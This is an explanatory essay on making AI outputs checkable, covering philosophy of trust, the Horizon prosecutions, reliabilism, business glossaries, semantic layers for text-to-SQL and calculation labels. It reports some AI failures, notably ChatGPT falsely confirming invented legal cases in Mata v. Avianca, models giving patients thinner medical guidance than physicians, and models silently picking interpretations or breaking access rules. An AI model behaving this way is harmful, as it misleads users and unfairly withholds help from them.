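# Transparency and auditability of AI outputs as a basis for trust, and the documentation that supports them

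## What it means to check an AI output rather than believe the system

People may rely on an AI system's answer because they believe the system, or because they can see the basis for the answer and check it. In most everyday use, they believe the system because the answer reads well, the tool has been right before, or a well-known company makes it. Work on transparency and auditability is meant to make checking possible, and much of it concerns the records and documents that a checker needs.

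Suppose a retailer has connected an AI assistant to its sales database so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language instead of writing database queries. A manager types "What was our return rate last quarter?" and gets a single percentage. She wants to use it to decide whether to tighten the returns policy. What would justify her relying on that figure?

Someone explaining why she trusts a return rate from an AI assistant might say that the assistant has always been right so far, that the vendor is reputable, or that the finance director uses it too. Or she might check which orders the assistant included, what it divided by what (a return rate can count items, orders or money), and whether an analyst gets the same result from the same data. The vendor's reputation and the finance director's use of the assistant would support any other percentage just as well, so she has to check the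 calculation to learn whether this one is right.

### Terms

People use the terms in this area loosely. "Trust" in particular can mean a feeling, an action or sometimes a property of software, so it helps to define a few terms.

- *Trust* is willingness to depend on a system without checking it each time.
- *Reliance* is acting on an output, whatever one feels about the system. A manager who distrusts the assistant but has a meeting in ten minutes may rely on it all the same.
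- *Appropriate reliance* means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting outputs that are wrong.
- *Transparency* is the availability of information about a system, its data and how it produced an output.
- *Explainability* is the extent to which people can understand how the system arrives at its outputs.
- An output is *verifiable* if someone else can test its correctness at a reasonable cost.
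- An output is *traceable* if someone can follow it back to the data, sources, software versions and steps that produced it.
- A system is *auditable* if an independent person can assess it against a stated standard, from evidence that somebody has kept.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, with which it is often confused. The paper defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against an existing standard. Auditability is the capacity of a system, and of the organisation around it, to undergo an audit. It depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, among other things. An auditor who arrives after the event can use only the records that someone decided to keep. The paper argues that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable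 in itself, although both help. It also cites Michael Power, who studies auditing, for the point that an audit is partly a process of making things auditable.

Verifiability, traceability and auditability are also separate properties. Suppose a chatbot answers that 8,633 is 89 times 97, and its operator keeps no logs and publishes nothing. Nobody can trace the answer or audit the tool, but anyone can verify the answer by multiplying the numbers by hand, which requires neither tracing nor auditing.

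Suppose a team at the retailer forecasts demand for winter coats three years ahead and stores the input data, the model version and every processing step. The team can trace the forecast back to individual rows of data, but no one can test today whether it is right. If the team also never wrote down what an acceptable forecast would be and doesn't show its files to outsiders, an auditor has no way to check the forecast or how it was made.

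A system can be auditable without having the other two properties. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants for "potential". The employer deletes each applicant's file after a month but keeps the pass rates by sex and age group, along with a written rule on how far those rates may differ. An outside auditor can check the pass rates against the rule but cannot trace a rejected applicant's score of 61 back to the deleted file. It is also hard to say what test would show that 61 was correct. Verma and colleagues count traceability among the ingredients of auditability, so they would probably call this software only weakly auditable.

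### Visibility and belief

Being able to see the data, steps and test results behind an answer is different from believing the system, and either can occur without the other. An analyst may read every line of the query behind the return rate and conclude that it is wrong. A manager who cannot read query code may feel reassured by seeing the same lines, despite learning nothing from them.

The definition of trust given above draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (Baier, 1991), described trust as an alternative to vigilance. To trust someone with a matter is to leave it to them, give them some discretion, and see no need, for a while, to check up. Baier thought this worth defending. A client who stands over his builder and questions every move may find that she quits, and he had little reason to hire her if he knows so much better. Checking everything also means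 giving up a great deal, mostly opportunities. But Baier thought it foolish not to mix trust on some matters with checks on others. A surprise visit to a babysitter would be offensive, but an arranged phone call to a new one is sensible. She found no rule for where to draw the line, and said the really hard questions were about details such as the timing of the audits.

Part of Baier's account of trust does not carry over to software. For her, trust includes a belief in the other person's goodwill, and trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. A relative whose bank sends the same flowers every birthday is dependable, but that alone does not make the relative trustworthy. In Baier's terms, the manager relies on the assistant but does not trust it, and she may or may not trust the people who built it and run it. This field uses a thinner sense of trust, which means relying on a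 system without checking it and requires no belief in its goodwill. One of Baier's reasons for not checking on people was tact, which does not apply to software because software cannot be offended.

That leaves the cost of checking, which one can write down roughly. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

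*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If two answers in a hundred are wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and £50,000 is at stake, the check is worth up to £900. With £500 at stake, it is worth up to £9, which is less than the cost of an analyst's time. The formula is crude, and its weak point is that the manager seldom knows *q*, the probability that this particular answer is wrong.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill challenged the assumption that openness produces trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) observed that British institutions were publishing more than ever, from league tables to the minutes of obscure committees, while people reported trusting them less. Her explanation was that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. It can release large amounts of unsorted material. People who know their words will become public may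 shade the truth, or write references so bland that they are useless. Material that passes through many hands can also lose any sign of who first asserted it.

On her account, the ability to trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some checks on that source does support trust. Agreement among sources is not enough, because they may have copied one another, and buying more copies of the same newspaper does not make its story more credible. The aim should therefore be well-placed trust, which she says grows out of active inquiry, rather than simply more trust. If a vendor persuades staff to trust an assistant that is wrong a third of the time, it has led them to rely on the assistant too much.

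O'Neill objected to deception, which is deliberate, and an assistant that picks the wrong table is not deceiving anyone in her sense. Her argument still applies, because a log of ten thousand lines that nobody reads will hide a wrong filter about as well as secrecy would. She also complained that regulators chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure, and that people then worked to the indicators. Similarly, an AI system could pass an audit of how many of its answers carry a citation even if the citations did not support the answers. She wanted institutions to give their account to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence.

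She was also sceptical of what people say about trust. They tell pollsters that they distrust the water company and then drink the water. She argued that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Usage figures for a workplace assistant that staff cannot avoid deserve the same caution, since they measure reliance rather than trust.

In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, the computer scientist Jade Alglave (2026) argues that users grant trust, so designers can only offer them justifications for relying on a system. She lists ten, including provenance, checkability, legibility and contestability, and applies them to the example of her grandmother, who has to renew a passport through an AI interface. Here, checkability means that someone can compare the application with the official requirements, and contestability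 means that there is a workable way to challenge a rejection. Alglave offers the list as a starting point for discussion and has not tested it.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system that kept the accounts of its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of the branches, began to see shortfalls on the system that they could not explain. The Post Office used those figures to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters and Post Office employees for theft and fraud.

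The law helped the Post Office. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer records in court to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reported that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Its repeal revived an older common-law presumption that computers work properly. As Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, the defendant now had to show that the computer had not been working. According to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 that prosecution would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

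Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that more than 700 sub-postmasters were convicted between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office did not have to prove that the Horizon software was reliable, and the defendants who blamed it could not establish that it was at fault. The 2019 judgment in Bates v Post Office found that Horizon contained errors and defects that could cause apparent shortfalls.

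Formally, a defendant could use evidence to rebut the courts' presumption that a computer was working correctly, but that evidence was inside a system the other side ran. The presumption therefore put the whole burden of checking on the people with the least access to the system. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* calls the challenge of rebutting it frequently insurmountable, particularly where a substantial institution operates the system.

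It is less clear that section 69 would have saved the sub-postmasters. The rule was about the computer, and Horizon may well have handled most transactions correctly, so a witness could perhaps have said in good faith that it worked. A sub-postmaster needed a way to trace one shortfall in one branch back to the transactions behind it. The Ministry of Justice has warned, as the Law Gazette also reported, that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down. This is Baier's point about universal checking, applied to the courts. It is a reason not to demand proof about every machine in every case, but hardly a reason to stop a defendant from examining the transactions when the machine's figure is the case against her.

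### Believing a process that nobody can see into

Scientists use large epidemic simulations even though no one can follow every step of them, and they seem right to do so. A rule against believing any computer whose workings we cannot inspect, which Horizon might seem to support, would therefore rule out far too much.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, begin their explanation with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that matters for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek spell this out as a failure of access and surveyability: the person cannot reach every step, and could not check them all in a finite time if she did. The opacity is essential when no human could do so. If justification required surveying every step, nobody would ever be justified in believing an essentially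 opaque process.

Their way out adapts Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief has justification if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, *computational reliabilism*, a person *S* has justification for believing a result *p* if that belief comes from *m*, where *m* is a reliable computer simulation. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, and a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. As a comparison of probabilities:

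P(next result is trustworthy | *m* is reliable) > P(next result is trustworthy | *m* is unreliable and was lucky once).

Everything then depends on how anyone knows that *m* is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources.

1. *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly computes the model its makers wrote down. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world. For the retailer, verification would test the query against the company's own formula, and validation would compare the result with a count of returned goods in the warehouse.
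2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models that differ in structure and see whether they give the same result. Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of movement between regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional model put the share of the population affected 5 to 10% higher.
3. *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Techniques that work tend to survive and carry their record into new programs.
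4. *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within the range they would expect.

These differ in strength. Expert judgment is rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, while verification and validation rest on mathematics. O'Neill's newspapers bear on robustness. Three assistants that share one language model and one sales table may all agree on the wrong return rate, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that the rate is correct.

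Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to algorithms generally, including machine learning, and presents it as a rival to transparency. Justifying an output through transparency means looking inside the algorithm and showing the path that led to the output. Durán instead relies on evidence from outside the algorithm, which he calls reliability indicators. These cover technical performance, such as error rates and data handling, how well the algorithm embodies accepted scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and the scrutiny it receives from a community through debate and replication. He adds that reliability is a propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record.

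Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that overfitting did not explain the first result. Durán denies that these results justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any body of knowledge about them. He also denies that transparency would help, because the features that produced a verdict cannot also justify it.

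The objection to relying on accuracy alone seems right, but the objection to transparency is too quick. Someone who discovers that the network classifies people as criminals because of the curve of their mouths has an excellent reason to reject its output. Inspecting a system can give grounds for rejecting an output even when it cannot justify one, and Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of transparency might argue along these lines.

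### A record and a check

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a track record is evidence about the system's average answer, while a check is evidence about a particular one. Suppose the retailer's analysts grade 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 980 correct. Suppose also that 50 of the questions were about returns, and that 15 of the 20 errors were among those because two tables record returns differently. Then the assistant was right on 70% of the returns questions and more than 99% of the others. The manager's percentage is about returns, and she cannot tell from the overall score of 98% that such answers are less reliable.

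Durán gives similar real cases. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' judgment. A pneumonia risk model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients had received, while physicians assumed the model compared patients under the same care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because the model was accurate on average could have made a serious mistake.

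By contrast, an analyst who checks the return rate by recomputing it from the orders learns whether that percentage is right, but almost nothing about whether the answer to tomorrow's question will be. The analyst also takes for granted the sales records, the company's definition and their own arithmetic. As O'Neill says of safeguards in general, at some point we just have to trust. Sometimes no check is available, as with the three-year coat forecast, where the record of earlier forecasts is nearly all anyone has to go on.

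But a record is useful only to the extent that people can access it. Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on this point. Ordinary process reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable in fact, while Durán and Formanek add that anyone who vouches for a source of reliability must be able to give reasons for it. Researchers learn nothing from a simulation of segregation if a faulty random-number generator produced its starting positions, so the generator needs a warrant too, as does whatever that warrant relies on. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

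Computational reliabilism therefore requires transparency about how an algorithm was tested, even though the algorithm itself can stay closed. Someone has to be able to find out who graded the 1,000 answers, which questions they chose, which version of the assistant they tested and whether they counted refusals as errors. The defendants in the Horizon cases had no usable record of this sort. The Post Office had a growing list of convictions, but these were not evidence that the software worked, because they rested on the presumption that it did.

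### Conditions for warranted reliance

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They note that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a specific case. They presuppose accuracy and add three conditions: epistemic humility, resistance to epistemic injustice, and epistemic access. Each condition has a threshold that depends on the stakes, and exceeding one threshold does not make up for missing another.

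*Epistemic humility* requires a system to signal the limits of its competence in a form that users can act on, and to keep doing so when they question its answers. Its example is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When doubts arose, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. A warning on the first answer would have helped little if ChatGPT had still confirmed the cases when asked about them.

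*Resistance to epistemic injustice* requires a system not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In the IatroBench benchmark, five models gave fuller guidance on the same clinical facts when the question appeared to come from a physician. A psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient asking about the same problem got a generic referral. A system that reports a return rate can also fail this condition, for example if a shop assistant points out that half of the "returns" were exchanges but has no way to get the correction into the system.

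*Epistemic access* is the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest what an output rests on. Karnatak and colleagues divide it into verifiable links between claims and evidence, inspectable retrieval, and contestability. Citations alone do not provide this access. A lawyer can dismiss an invented case once she finds that it does not exist, but she has to read a real case carefully to discover that it does not support the point. Users who pay close attention to such misleading signals fall into what Karnatak and colleagues call misinformed deference, and urging them to be more careful may make it worse.

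The framework is normative. It has no scoring method, and its makers chose its cases as illustrations. The claim that all the conditions are necessary also looks too strong as a claim about users. A manager who has recomputed the return rate by hand has adequate grounds for relying on that figure, however badly the assistant signals its limits. The framework works better as an account of what a system should provide to people who cannot redo its work.

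Access would mean that the manager can trace the percentage to the orders behind it, see why the assistant used one returns table and left out another, and have somebody correct the answer if that choice was wrong. The sub-postmasters could dispute a figure but could not inspect what was behind it, and their objections did not stop the prosecutions. Some vendors will refuse to disclose this much for commercial reasons. Karnatak and colleagues argue that these vendors should instead provide audits, summaries of the evidence or a way to raise challenges, and that vendors who provide none of these should not present the system as trustworthy for high-stakes use.

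## Writing a glossary that fixes what the terms in an answer mean

Even a manager who can trace a return rate to the orders behind it cannot tell whether the rate is right until someone defines "return". Suppose the assistant reports 4,200 returns last quarter. It may have counted items or parcels, included or excluded exchanges, and dated each return by when the customer posted it or when the warehouse accepted it. Those three choices allow eight defensible counts. An analyst who recomputes the figure and gets 3,650 does not know whether the assistant made a mistake or used a different definition. If a glossary entry settles all three choices, only one count is correct, and a mismatch means someone made an error.

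*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of awkward database questions, defines this formally. For a question *q*, a database *D* and background knowledge *K*, let *f*(*q*, *D*, *K*) be the set of database queries that answer the question correctly. Two queries count as different if their results would differ for some state of the database. The question is ambiguous if the set contains two or more queries, and unanswerable if it contains none. A glossary is part of *K*, and a good entry reduces the set to exactly one query.

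Language models often choose one member of this set without saying so. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four recent models on turning ordinary questions into SQL, the usual language for querying databases. One request asked for the average rental price of films per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Each of the 204 tests had one ambiguous request like this and two that each specified one reading. The researchers instructed the models to state any assumption that mattered and to supply the alternative. Even so, in the tests where a model could compute both readings when asked for each, it gave both for the ambiguous request only 15 to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

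How a term is defined can change an answer a great deal. One question in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The benchmark's official answer is 2,260, which counts rows, but counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues also cite an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single high-debt year in one country counted as much as a long run of them in another. The study reported growth of −0.1% a year in high-debt countries. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, the figure is 2.2%.

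When a model's answer included its interpretation, that interpretation matched its SQL at least 99% of the time. Readers can generally believe a note such as "exchanges included", but they still need a glossary to know whether their company's definition includes exchanges.

### Writing an entry

For the retailer, the work might go like this.

1. Collect the terms that people ask about. The log of questions to the assistant is the best source, followed by the headings of existing reports. Forty terms that somebody maintains are worth more than four hundred that nobody does.
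2. Find the competing meanings. Ask each department to write down its own definition, and read the queries its analysts already run, which may not match. The choices that Xu and colleagues tested make a useful checklist: what to count, at what level to average, whether a cutoff includes its own value, and what to do with ties and missing data.
3. Choose one meaning for the plain word and give the others different names.
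4. Name an owner who can settle disputes and approve changes.
5. Write the definition, then list inclusions, exclusions and synonyms separately.
6. Try it on awkward cases. Have two people sort the same twenty transactions without conferring. Wherever they disagree, the definition is still open.
7. Date the entry, number the version and keep the old ones.
8. Link every answer that uses the term to the version it used.

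Part 4 of ISO/IEC 11179, an international standard for metadata registries (catalogues that describe an organisation's data), sets rules for wording definitions. That part dates from 2004, and the catalogue page for ISO's *Information technology* (2004) lists it as current after a review in 2015. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2022) reprints it in full.

The standard requires that a definition be in the singular, state what the concept is and not only what it is not, be a descriptive phrase or sentence, use only commonly understood abbreviations, and contain no definitions of other terms. It also makes eight recommendations, including that a definition should allow only one interpretation, stand alone, avoid circularity, and leave out reasons, uses and procedures.

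An entry that a busy team might write breaks many of these rules at once:

> *Returns:* Goods the customer did not keep (see RMA policy). Used for the return rate.

The term is plural. The definition specifies only what the customer did not do, so it would also cover a coat the customer gave to a charity shop. Most readers outside the warehouse won't know that RMA stands for "return merchandise authorisation", and they have to open another document to learn what counts. The last sentence is about use. A better entry might look like this.

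| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Return |
| Definition | An item that a customer has given back to the retailer and that the retailer has accepted for a refund. |
| Includes | Faulty items; online purchases that customers hand in at a shop; items with a partial refund |
| Excludes | Exchanges; parcels that the courier could not deliver; refunds where the customer keeps the item |
| Counting rule | Each item counts once, on the day the retailer accepts it |
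| Synonyms | Refunded item; send-back (used in shops) |
| Related terms | Exchange; refund; return rate |
| Owner | Head of finance reporting |
| Version | 3, in force from 1 February 2026. Version 2 included exchanges. |

The word "accepted" matters because it specifies which event sets the date. One definition rejected in the standard's examples bases a shipment's receipt date on when the shipment "is delivered", which could mean when the goods are unloaded or when the customer actually gets them. Under the retailer's entry, a coat that a customer posts on 30 March and the warehouse accepts on 2 April falls in the second quarter. Because this entry uses the word "refund", the entry for *refund* cannot describe it as money paid for a return, or each definition would depend on the other.

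The counting rule and exclusions are separate from the definition because the standard puts such material in other fields. The standard also describes its rules as stricter than an ordinary glossary needs. Unlike a dictionary, which can list several senses of a word, a registry should have one preferred definition in each context and mark the others as deprecated. The stricter rule suits AI outputs because someone looking at a figure on a slide cannot tell which of several definitions was used to calculate it.

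### Evidence from human readers

Little direct evidence shows that glossaries help people judge AI answers. The closest experiment is in *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols* (2020), where 27 people, most of them doctoral students, answered questions about a machine-learning paper. They used an ordinary PDF reader for one question and ScholarPhi, a tool that shows definitions when the reader clicks a term, for another. With ScholarPhi, they answered about 45 seconds faster and were more confident, but they were no more likely to be correct.

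One question, which required readers to find every meaning of the symbol *T* in the paper, largely explains the lack of improvement. The tool's list of definitions was incomplete, but readers assumed it was complete, and almost everyone who used the tool for that question got it wrong. Overreliance starts when readers are confident without being accurate, so an entry that covers only some uses of a term should be marked as incomplete. ScholarPhi also put a glossary at the front of the paper, and readers used it less than any other feature. Only six of the 27 spent ten seconds or more on it, while nearly all opened definitions from within the text. This is a fair argument for linking entries from answers rather than relying on a separate page, although the evidence comes from one paper and a small group.

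Other evidence is more indirect. *A Contextual Help Browser Extension to Assist Digital Illiterate Internet Users* (2026) reports that 88% of participants found its pop-up definitions clear and that none found them distracting. Those opinions do not show that the definitions helped anyone judge a page better. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports that human experts wrote correct queries for 72.37% of the questions in the BIRD benchmark unaided, and for 92.96% when each question came with a short note on definitions and data. But the experts were writing queries rather than checking someone else's answer, and they did not have to look for the relevant note.

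### From a page to an enforced definition

The retailer can publish its definition of a return for staff to read, add it to the text the model receives with each question, or build it into software that controls the queries. Publishing the definition lets readers notice when an answer doesn't match it, but does not change what the assistant computes. A model that receives the definition will usually follow it, but is not guaranteed to.

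Software can enforce a glossary's definitions through a semantic layer. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines this layer as a formally specified mapping between business concepts and the tables of a database. The layer holds the approved definition of each metric and limits how queries may join tables and filter rows. In one common design, the model picks a metric, such as "returns", and a breakdown, such as "by region", and the software writes the SQL from a stored formula. If the metric does not exist, the user gets an error message.

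*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared this design with models that write their own SQL. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They ran 11 insurance questions 20 times each. On the original tables, the layer correctly answered every question it could express and could not answer the rest, scoring 72.7% overall against 64.5% for model-written SQL. After they added three tables that joined some of the original ones, the layer scored 98.2% with one model and 100% with another, while model-written SQL scored 90.0% and 84.1%.

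They say the query is sure to be correct only if the model picks the right metric and breakdown, so their conclusion that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" goes too far. A model that picks "refunds" when the manager meant "returns" will get a correct query for the wrong metric, with no error message. Readers therefore still need the published entry. Ideally the company generates the page, the model's text and the software's rules from one file, so that their definitions stay consistent.

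### The Cube benchmark

In April 2026, Cube, another company that sells semantic layers, published a test of what happens when a model merely receives the definitions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work there, put 100 questions about a public retail dataset to three models. Each model tried each question twice, once with only the list of tables and columns and once with a document of definitions as well. An analyst wrote the document by hand in ordinary prose. The paper calls it a semantic layer, but no software enforced it. It also gives the document's size as 4 KB, although its 8,969 characters come to about twice that.

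One question dropped out because its reference query needed too much memory. On the other 99, accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%.

| Model | Tables and columns only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains came mostly from facts that no one could infer from the table names. "Sales" without further detail meant online sales. The inventory table recorded a new count of the same stock every day, so models that added up the daily counts reported totals about a thousand times too high. The data ended in 2009, but without the document the models calculated "last quarter" from today's date and found nothing. With the document, each model also got a few questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it,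 though some of this may be chance because the comparison used single attempts.

Nearly a third of the answers stayed wrong. Many needed percentiles, correlations or rankings that the document did not define, and others needed very complex queries or had ambiguous wording. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect that a longer document would fix them, but did not test one.

Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, although any bias should have affected both conditions alike. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset but had not seen the questions "in their final form", so the analyst may have seen drafts. A company's glossary, written before anyone knows what staff will ask, might help less.

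Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* tells buyers that a stronger model will not close the gap, but a comparison of three models of similar age cannot establish that. In Ganz and Perigaud's test, the score for free SQL on the original tables rose from 32.7% with a 2023 model to 64.5% with 2026 models. Part of the gap should still remain, because better SQL skills cannot supply this retailer's rule on whether to count exchanges.

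### GROUND and its checks

In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) then tested what software can add by checking each query before it runs. The main experiment used 100 questions about invented car-dealership data; 82 called for a query and 18 for a refusal or a clarifying question. The four systems compared all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One baseline received only the tables and columns, another received table and column descriptions found by keyword search, and a third received the approved definitions. GROUND received the definitions, the approved links between tables, conventions for ambiguous and undefined terms, and the access rule for the person asking. For example, a manager for the West region may see only dealers in the West.

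GROUND's entry for service revenue holds a formula, the filters that every query must apply (closed orders, retail customers, posted lines, active dealers) and the permitted breakdowns. Before a query runs, the software checks that:

- every table and column exists;
- the formula matches the approved one;
- the query joins tables only along approved links;
- it counts at the right level, for instance repair orders rather than the lines within them;
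- the required filters are present;
- the user's access rule is present and no wider than it should be;
- the query has a date limit where it needs one, so that it does not scan everything.

If a check fails, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to revise the query or decline.

| System | Correct values | Questions that broke access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tables and columns only | 0% | 78% |
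| Retrieved descriptions | 0% | 53% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 35% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% |

When given only definitions, the model used the right formulas and filters throughout but still broke the access rules on 35% of questions. On real American vehicle-safety data, with 40 reference queries that Pillai's team wrote by hand, it broke them on 33% of questions, while GROUND again broke none.

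Pillai concludes that only enforcement delivers this kind of protection. The experiment does not quite show that, because the baseline with definitions never received the access rule. It shows that a definition of revenue does not include a rule about who may see it. GROUND's log suggests that a model may seldom break a rule it has been given, since the first attempt passed the checks for 73 of the 82 queries. Most of the improvement probably came from supplying the rules. The checks caught the remaining failures, which allows a company to promise compliance rather than expect it in most cases.

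The promise also depends on how good the checks are. GROUND was scored with the same checks it uses to reject queries, so its rate of zero is partly built in, and Pillai acknowledges that the checks may miss violations in unusual SQL. GROUND used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the simplest baseline, 10,714 per question against 2,140. The average time rose from 6.1 to 7.8 seconds.

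Pillai then put 40 deliberately difficult questions to four models from three providers, running GROUND three times on each. GROUND never broke a filter or access rule on any of them. Enforcement made the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, safer, but the model still produced correct values only a quarter of the time.

Recognising an undefined term still depended on the model's judgment. When asked about "year-over-year change", which had no approved metric, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a growth formula in all three runs. The software could check a query against approved formulas and a list of terms known to be undefined, but neither included this phrase. The best model correctly handled only 86% of the questions that called for a refusal or clarification.

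### How glossaries fail

A longer glossary only partly prevents such inventions. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025) describes staff who say "megger the motor" (test its insulation with a particular brand of instrument) without realizing that this is jargon. Nobody can list every such phrase, some acronyms have several meanings, and too many definitions in the prompt can distract the model. It may work better for software to check each answer against the glossary and mark any term without an entry, so that the reader knows where the model has supplied its own meaning.

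Relying on the model to respond with clarifying questions is unlikely to be enough. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most could identify a majority of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but they responded with a clarifying question at most about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered that rate further. If definitions have the same effect, a partial glossary could make clarifying questions less likely for the terms the glossary leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested this.

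Entries also go out of date. The document in the Cube benchmark fixed the current date as 31 December 2009, which was right for that dataset. If someone added the sales for 2010, that line would make every answer about "last quarter" wrong. At the retailer, version 3 of "return" stopped counting exchanges, so a chart covering both version 2 and version 3 would show a fall in returns that never happened. The owner should review an entry once a year and whenever a policy or table changes, and anyone comparing two periods should recompute both under the same version.

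Two departments may each have a good definition of the same term. Finance counts items it has refunded as returns, while the warehouse counts everything that comes back, including exchanges, because it has to staff the unpacking. If the model receives both definitions under the word "return", a question about returns is ambiguous again. Sullutrone and colleagues call this "conflicting knowledge" and include it among the types of ambiguity in their benchmark, where ten models treated about half of all ambiguous questions as answerable as written. Because the warehouse still needs its count, it can keep the figure under another name, such as "item received back", and the entry for each term can point to the other. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found almost no peer-reviewed research on inconsistent definitions of business metrics, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

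The glossary may be wrong. Audits cited by Rumiantsau and Fokeev found that 7 to 10% of the explanatory notes in the BIRD benchmark were missing or incorrect, even though the people who built it were careful. When software enforces a glossary, an error is harder to notice because it affects every answer, so the reports all agree. The software also rejects correct queries that conflict with the error. Similarly, a computer-checked proof can be valid but rest on the wrong definition.

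GROUND's main experiment had this weakness, since the same semantic layer generated 70 of its reference queries, and a mistaken formula in that layer would have counted as correct. The queries for the vehicle data were written by hand, so they are better evidence. The retailer can do a similar check on a small scale by taking twenty items from the returns shelf, finding out from the paperwork what happened to each, and seeing whether the entry counts the ones it should.

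## Labelling a calculated figure so that others can recompute it

A glossary entry for "return" defines which items count as returned, but a return *rate* also needs a denominator. Suppose the retailer took 40,000 orders between 1 July and 30 September 2026, for 100,000 units and €4,000,000 in sales. Customers returned items from 3,200 of those orders, 5,000 units in all, and the retailer refunded €480,000. The manager's question, "What was our return rate last quarter?", has three correct answers, depending on whether the rate is based on orders, units or sales value.

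| Basis | Calculation | Return rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 3,200 ÷ 40,000 | 8.0% |
| Units | 5,000 ÷ 100,000 | 5.0% |
| Money | €480,000 ÷ €4,000,000 | 12.0% |

The average order contains 2.5 units and counts as returned if any unit comes back, so the order rate is higher than the unit rate. The money rate is higher still because customers returned the more expensive items. The average unit sold for €40, while the average refund was €96. Someone planning warehouse shifts needs the unit rate, and the finance director probably wants the money rate. If a slide shows only "8.0%", neither can see that it is the wrong rate for their purpose.

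A *calculation label* is a note attached to a figure that gives its formula, inputs, filters, period, unit and version. A good label lets someone with the same data recompute the figure without asking whoever produced it.

### Test orders and late returns

Even with orders as the basis, the result depends on which orders are counted. The retailer's web team places test orders to check that the online checkout works. If 1,000 of the 40,000 orders were tests, and none of them had a return, removing them raises the rate from 8% to 8.2% (3,200 ÷ 39,000).

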